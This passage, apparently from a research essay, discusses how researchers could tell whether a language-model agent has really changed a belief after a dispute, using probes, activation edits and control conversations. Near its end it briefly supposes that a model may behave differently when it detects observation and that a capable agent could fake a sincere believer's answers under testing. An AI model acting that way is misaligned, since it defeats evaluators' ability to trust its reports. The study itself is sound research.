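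The probes were trained on the ideal assistant's beliefs, so they measure how well a researcher can recover the correct belief from the activations, and could miss a mistaken belief that the model holds and acts on. The study also concerns a user's preferences rather than the truth of a statement. But its design would suit an agent better than the design of most truth-probe studies, because evidence accumulates over several rounds and the model makes a choice in each one. In the lightning experiment, the researcher could decode the agent's estimate of the risk to a mast after each inspection report, edit the estimate, and see whether the agent changes its order for the rod.

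### Which methods researchers have compared

None of these five studies uses embedding similarity to measure belief. Slocum and colleagues do use cosine similarity between texts, but to compare their topics, which it can do reasonably well. They pushed a finetuned model's activations further in the direction that training had moved them, then compared the text it produced with the training documents. High similarity meant that the implanted subject was influencing the model even on unrelated prompts.

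Adding embedding similarity to the comparison would take little extra work. A researcher could run an encoder on the replies that a judge has already labelled as fitting the true or the false claim, and check whether the similarity scores predict those labels and the probe readings. Because of how encoders handle negation, the replies should include some that affirm the claim and some that deny it in nearly the same words. The table lists the comparisons above alongside the earlier evidence on stated beliefs, self-ratings and choices.

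| Methods | Study | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and behaviour | Slocum and colleagues | 24 implanted falsehoods | Good for document-trained claims; poor for prompted ones, which passed the standard probe and failed under pressure |
| Probe and behaviour | Sturgeon and colleagues | Falsehoods accepted by historical characters, and harmful falsehoods | Broad agreement that persona finetuning changes least; correlation of 0.21 for individual claims, and none within categories under emergent misalignment |
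| Probe and behaviour | Dies and colleagues | Stability of beliefs about cities, medicines and words | Expected direction in 30 of 36 settings, with small effects |
| Probe and stated belief | Nutter and colleagues | Whether real and made-up things exist | Same ranking of training methods; disagreement about which things changed |
| Probe and choices | Tsvilodub and colleagues | A user's preferences about flights | Same ranking of models; no clear link from case to case |
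| Probe and self-rating | Martorell and Bianchi | Models' wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity | Very weak before the question, stronger after it |
| Stated belief and tool choice | Geng and colleagues | Opinions before and after debate or reading | Uncertain, with totals for only four to six models |
| Stated probability and decisions | Yamin and colleagues | Medical diagnoses | Decisions mostly follow the probabilities but contain extra information |
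| Stated probability and bets | Pal and colleagues | Forecasting questions | Poor, in older models |
| Stated probability and decisions | Smolin and Wilder | One-off decisions under uncertainty | Good in the most capable models |
| Embedding similarity and either of the others | None of the studies in this table | – | Unknown |

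## What besides a change of belief can change the readings

Using several instruments guards against the faults of any one of them, but not against something other than belief that affects them all. Suppose that after the forty-turn dispute the agent writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a well-tested probe classifies the original claim as false, and the agent leaves the rod off the mast. The agent may have changed its mind, but philosophers have described several other states and changes that could produce the same readings, and most of them need a separate control.

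### A claim adopted for the task

People often rely on claims they don't believe. A builder may think the materials will probably arrive on time but plan the job as if they will be late, because a delay would be expensive. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this attitude acceptance. He argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is just as relevant. He also distinguishes acceptance from supposition and pretence.

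An agent that has argued with a client for forty turns may start working on the client's assumption without believing it. Its writing and orders for the job would then fit that assumption, so embedding scores and behaviour within the task would look the same as after a change of belief. A probe might not distinguish the two cases either. The prompted models that Slocum and colleagues studied behaved more like accepters than believers, yet a standard probe usually classified their false claims as true.

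Acceptance should vary with the practical stakes, but a researcher has to vary them carefully, because they can also change the choices of an agent that has only an ordinary belief. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in another strike should skip the rod when an unprotected strike costs twice as much as an unnecessary rod, and order it when the strike costs ten times as much. An ordinary belief is enough to explain that switch, so it isn't evidence of acceptance.

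She should multiply both costs by the same number instead. With c₁ as the cost of an unnecessary rod and c₂ as the cost of an unprotected strike, making both a hundred times larger leaves the threshold for ordering the rod unchanged:

100c₁ / (100c₁ + 100c₂) = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

When the stakes are much higher, a believer who minimises expected loss will make the same choice as before. An agent that had only accepted the client's claim may stop relying on it, but so might an agent that particularly dislikes large losses. The researcher should therefore ask for a probability at both levels of stakes, each in its own copy of the conversation. She also needs the same comparison from before the dispute, because some small models' stated probabilities shift with the stakes even when nobody has argued with them.

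Some AI researchers use "acceptance" differently from Bratman. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' definition, under which an agent accepts a claim if it acts as though it is certain the claim is true. They use acceptance in place of belief to avoid claims about what is in an AI system's mind. An agent that relied on a claim for a single task could meet their definition during that task, so meeting it doesn't rule out acceptance in Bratman's sense.

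### A change of character

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as role-players that can take on a wide range of characters. On this account, a dispute can make the model switch from a character who affirms a fact to one who denies it, without changing what the model has learned about lightning. The agent's texts should then change in style as well as stance. The probe readings should reflect whichever character is speaking, and the agent's choices should fit the denial while that character lasts.

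Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, favour this explanation for the probe readings that reversed during their conversations about consciousness and chakras. Gemma's answers changed too. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly in an empty context and none after the conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The researchers then added one more exchange, in which the user said the conversation had been an evaluation and the model's scripted reply criticised its earlier claims. The probe readings moved substantially back towards the correct answers, though not all the way.

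The quick reversal fits role-play, since one exchange can end a role. But this exchange also gave the model reasons to reconsider, and an agent that had really been persuaded might have reversed too. A cleaner control would end the role without criticising the claim. For example, a new user could take over the conversation and ask for a leaflet on lightning safety.

Researchers can also measure the character directly. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. The roles differed most along one direction, which Lu and colleagues called the Assistant Axis. Teachers and librarians were at one end, and ghosts and demons were at the other. During a conversation that gradually led a model to say it was conscious, the model's activations moved steadily away from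 the assistant end. When the researchers kept the activations within a set limit, the model no longer said it was conscious.

The same intervention could serve as a control in the lightning experiment. If the agent comes to deny the claim even when the researcher keeps its activations near the assistant end, the change didn't depend on the agent leaving its usual character. If the denial disappears, role-play becomes a more likely explanation, although the intervention could also affect how the model weighs arguments. The axis may also miss shallow roles. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, which are stable profiles that recur across contexts, from roles such as Charles Darwin, which a model can play while keeping most of its usual dispositions.

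### Beliefs that only some questions reach

Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she's the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) uses this example to argue that a list of someone's beliefs isn't enough to predict what they will do. The list also has to specify the elicitation conditions, meaning the situations in which each piece of information is available.

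In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent one state of mind by a whole family of credences, with a separate set for each condition. A rational agent in condition c then chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P_c(s) · u(a, s)

where s ranges over the possible states of the world, P_c(s) is the agent's credence in s under that condition, and u(a, s) is the value of taking action a if s is the case. With invented numbers, the lightning agent's "access table" before the dispute might look like this:

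| Elicitation condition | Credence that lightning can strike the same place twice |
|---|---|
| Planning a repair | 0.90 |
| Answering a science question | 0.85 |
| Discussing popular sayings | 0.10 |

Suppose the other party keeps quoting the saying that lightning never strikes twice. When the researcher repeats her question, the agent may treat it as a question about sayings. Its credence will then seem to have fallen from 0.85 to 0.10, even though no number in the table has changed. The probe reading could fall too, because probes respond to the surrounding text, and the agent's paragraphs would start to sound more like proverbs. But if the researcher asks for a repair plan in a separate copy of the conversation, the agent should still order the rod.

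To test this explanation, the researcher has to ask the question under every condition both before and after the dispute, and compare readings only within the same condition. She must also fix the list of conditions in advance. If every new prompt could count as a new condition, fragmentation would fit any result. Elga and Rayo recognise this danger and require conditions broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of the agent. They take no position on what mechanism produces the pattern, so a probe can't confirm or refute fragmentation by looking for separate stores of information.

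### Cases with no yes-or-no answer

A person may sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal and still act as though their own were superior. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that it is not quite right to say either that such a person has the belief or that they lack it. An agent that denies the claim about lightning but keeps ordering rods could be in a similar position.

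If an agent has an in-between belief, the instruments should disagree, and further testing should reproduce the disagreement instead of resolving it. Repeating the tests at least distinguishes such a belief from noise. If, in nine runs out of ten, the agent denies the claim in conversation but orders the rod, it has a stable mixed profile. If its answers and orders vary from run to run, the measurements may just be unreliable.

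No control will cleanly separate in-between belief from fragmentation. An agent that says one thing and does another can be described either way, and Elga and Rayo list earlier work by Schwitzgebel among the approaches that suit theirs. For a belief-change experiment, it matters more whether the agent's words and actions already conflicted before the dispute. If the agent used to affirm the claim and order the rod, and now denies the claim but still orders the rod, something has changed, even if it is too strong to say that the agent stopped believing the claim.

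Not all philosophers accept that such cases exist. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account of belief, including its supposed advantage in handling in-between cases. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't pursue, the more radical possibility that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about how the concept of belief applies to them. The mixed result would then reflect a limit of the concept rather than anything special about the agent's view of lightning.

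### Whose belief it is

A before-and-after comparison can show a change of belief only if both readings come from the same believer. Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, asks whether that believer is the base model, the model plus a system prompt, or the model plus a whole conversation. If two personas give incompatible answers, the model may be a platform that simulates several agents with different beliefs. It may also be a single agent with its own beliefs beneath the personas, and the contradiction could then mean that those beliefs are incoherent.

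Beckmann and Butlin compare the main candidates. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model as it runs in one conversation. They also add two candidates based on personas. The table applies each view to the lightning experiment.

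| Candidate believer | Could the dispute change its beliefs? | Who answers in a new conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, defined by its architecture and parameters | No, because the parameters stay fixed | The same believer |
| A virtual instance | Yes | A different believer |
| A thread, which continues even if another model takes over the conversation | Yes | A different believer |
| One persona within one conversation | Yes, but if the persona changes, a new believer replaces the old one | A different believer |
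| A persona across all of a model's conversations | Yes, though the same believer may keep the old view in other conversations | The same believer, if the persona is the same |

Someone who thinks the believer is the model will say that no conversation can change its beliefs. If the believer is instead a single persona in a single conversation, a dramatic enough dispute produces two believers, and neither need have changed its mind. Researchers can't use the instruments to determine which view is right, and the readings may be the same under every view. A researcher should therefore specify which entity her conclusion is about.

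A before-and-after study should use one version of one model throughout, which rules out some changes in which model is being measured. Some products switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation. The new model can't use the old one's stored internal results, so it has to reprocess the whole transcript, and the old model's plans can be lost. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model that had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" might hand over to one that reads the same half-line and settles on "habit".

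Where the researcher places the test sentence could also affect whose view the probe detects. In a small experiment with the conversation about consciousness, Beckmann and Butlin kept Qwen 3 32B's activations near the assistant end of the axis only while it wrote its own replies. During the user's turns, its position on the axis was nearly the same as without this intervention. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads the user's words. If truth directions behave similarly, a probe applied to a sentence in the user's turn could measure what the model thinks the user believes. The experiment covered one model and one conversation, and it didn't test a truth probe.

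Role-play also doesn't imply that nobody believes what the character says. Jonathan Birch holds that the character in a conversation only seems to be a lasting individual, partly because several pieces of hardware may process a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view, which they call illusionism about characters, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. If they are right, a character who denies a true claim could really believe it is false, and the experiment would have produced that false belief without changing the mind of whoever believed the claim.

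### A sentence that has come to mean something else

During the dispute, the other party might persuade the agent that "the same place" means the same point to the millimetre. The agent would then deny that lightning can strike the same place twice, while still thinking that a tower hit last year could be hit again. Its answer would change because it uses the phrase differently, even though its beliefs about lightning stay the same. Davidson's interpreter, who has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, faces the same ambiguity with every answer.

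Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" prompt is an extreme example. After the user asked for reversed answers, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%. The instruction had changed what "yes" and "no" conveyed, so the drop is poor evidence that the model had lost its knowledge of science.

A sentence can also lose its meaning for a speaker. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* distinguishes believing something from holding it true, which a person can do without understanding it. Similarly, an agent might repeat "lightning never strikes twice" as a formula, without concluding anything about towers or trees.

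If the agent has started to interpret a phrase differently, the readings should change for the original sentence but not for sentences that avoid the phrase. The probe might classify "lightning can strike the same place twice" as false and "a tower hit last year could be hit again" as true, and the agent would still order the lightning rod. Embedding similarity would help little, because the agent's paragraphs might fill with definitions whatever it believed. The researcher can write an unambiguous version of the claim before the experiment and ask about both versions each time. Afterwards, in a separate copy of the conversation, she can ask the agent what it takes "the same place" to mean.

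### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede base their case against current probes on acceptance and fragmentation. A probe learns to predict a label, such as "true", from activations. Like a believed claim, an accepted one influences what a model writes, occurs across many subjects and has to fit with other claims to some degree. To separate acceptance from belief, a probe would need training examples that differ in exactly that respect, and Friedman and Duede say that working out how to design them is itself a research task. Observing what the agent does when the stakes or the context change is more direct.

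They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues criticised the study of neural circuits without behaviour in 2017. One of their examples is a weakly electric fish that adjusts its electric field when another fish's field interferes with it. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that signals this broad were mostly used for communication, while prey produced signals that reached only a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

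Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training or standing instructions, its prompts, its available tools and how much of the conversation stays in its context. They also want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Repeating the lightning question after the dispute isn't a severe test of belief change, because that hypothesis would also pass if the agent had only accepted the denial or was playing a character.

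This is a good account of what would distinguish belief from acceptance, but it doesn't show that researchers have to wait before using internal evidence. Developers can train behaviour directly, and even a single instruction can make a model much harder to persuade. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' reports about themselves are often misleading and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. A capable agent could notice that the researcher is varying the stakes and give the answers a sincere believer would give.

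Probes may also be less coarse than feared. The adversarial probe that Slocum and colleagues built does not test for acceptance, but its success with prompted claims suggests that activations can contain distinctions that a standard truth probe misses.

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly, in ways that a conversation cannot. While a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the transcript unchanged and edited only the vectors stored for the model's own replies, pushing them slightly towards the assistant end of the axis. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". Over twelve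 further questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (ordinary assistant) to 9 (the conscious character).

The result is preliminary, but a similar edit would be useful in the lightning experiment. The researcher could change only what the model had stored while writing its own denials and leave the other party's arguments intact. If the agent then affirmed the claim again, its denial had probably depended more on the position it had already taken than on the arguments. Its answers alone could not show this, because every transcript contains both the arguments and the agent's earlier denials.

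Friedman and Duede point out that the findings of Geng and colleagues can be stated as changes in the models' reports and behaviour, without mentioning belief. That is enough to know when deciding whether to deploy an agent, but finding out whether the agent changed its mind requires knowing why its reports changed. To investigate this, a researcher should choose hypotheses based on the agent's behaviour, then use edits to the model's internals to help decide between them.

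### A worked experiment

The researcher first tests her instruments on cases where she has good reason to expect a particular result. In one, the agent doesn't know whether a mast has a rod, then reads a reliable inspection log that records one. In another, she openly asks the agent to argue the wrong side in a debate. Each instrument should register a change of belief in the first case but not the second. A standard probe might fail the second test, and if it does, she can't use it to rule out role-play. She also checks her stance classifier on nearly identical sentences that contradict each other, and her probe on negated sentences in long conversations.

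She then picks about fifty settled claims on different subjects, including the one about lightning. Before any dispute, she measures each claim several times under every condition she plans to use later. These measurements give her the access table she needs to recognise fragmentation.

Some agents then go through the forty-turn dispute. Others have a control conversation of the same length, in which the other party argues just as hard about something unrelated. This control is needed because *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowers models' confidence, so an agent could become less sure about lightning even if the conversation never mentioned it. A third group talks to someone who defends the claim, which tests whether agents simply agree with whoever is speaking.

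At turn forty, she saves the conversation and makes a separate copy for each test, so that no question can influence another. In every copy, she records the activations before asking anything. She repeats the original question in one copy and spells out its terms in another. In a third she asks for a probability, and in a fourth she asks for an order for the rod with both costs multiplied by a hundred. In another, a new user with no stated opinion takes over and asks for the safety leaflet. She uses the last set to test implications that never came up in the dispute, such as whether a hiker should shelter under a tree that lightning hit last summer, or whether an insurer should charge more for a tower with a history of strikes.

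Suppose the average stated probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in the dispute group and from 0.90 to 0.80 in the control group. The effect of the dispute is

(0.30 − 0.90) − (0.80 − 0.90) = −0.50

If the new user gets an average of 0.70 from the dispute group and 0.80 from the control group, the remaining effect is −0.20 − (−0.10) = −0.10. This is a fifth of the original effect, so most of the original effect depended on the other party or on the role the agent had taken in that exchange. The group that heard the claim defended helps to separate those two explanations.

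In a fresh conversation without the transcript, the agent should return to its original answer under every explanation, because the dispute didn't alter its parameters. That answer wouldn't help the researcher distinguish the explanations, so she should include only the notes the agent wrote for its own later use. An agent that has changed its mind might write that masts don't need rods after a strike, while one that has only accepted the claim for the job might write that the client wants the job planned on that assumption. If she had changed the agent by training instead, a fresh conversation with no notes would be one of the main tests.

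The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts for an agent that now denies the claim when she repeats the original question. "Reverts" means that the agent affirms the claim again.

| Explanation | Both costs multiplied by 100 | New user | Terms spelled out | Unrelated implications | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | Still denies | Still denies | Still denies | Fit the denial | "False" in every copy |
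| Acceptance | Reverts | Reverts if the new request is a separate task | Still denies | Fit the denial only within the task | No clear prediction |
| Role-play | Still denies, in character | Reverts | Still denies, in character | Fit the denial while the character lasts | Follows the character |
| Fragmentation | No effect | Depends on which condition the request matches | Depends on the condition | Same as under those conditions before the dispute | Varies by condition, as it did before |
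| In-between belief | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed, in the same way on each repeat | No clear prediction |
| Change of persona | Still denies | Still denies unless the old persona returns | Still denies | Fit the denial, alongside new attitudes on other subjects | "False", with a shift on the Assistant Axis |
| Change of meaning | Still denies | Still denies | Reverts | Fit the original belief | "False" for the original sentence, "true" for the spelled-out one |

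The table has no column for embedding similarity because the agent's text could change in nearly the same way under every explanation. The measure can still help the researcher find transcripts where style and stance changed together, which would be worth checking for role-play.

Real results will be less clear-cut than the table, since an agent could be partly persuaded and partly playing along. The researcher should therefore write down her predictions before running the experiment, including how large an effect must remain to count as having survived. She can then shift the activations back towards "true" in the copies where the denial persists. If the agent's answer, its order for the rod and its advice to the hiker all revert, one internal state probably influenced all three. If only the answer reverts, something else is guiding what the agent does.
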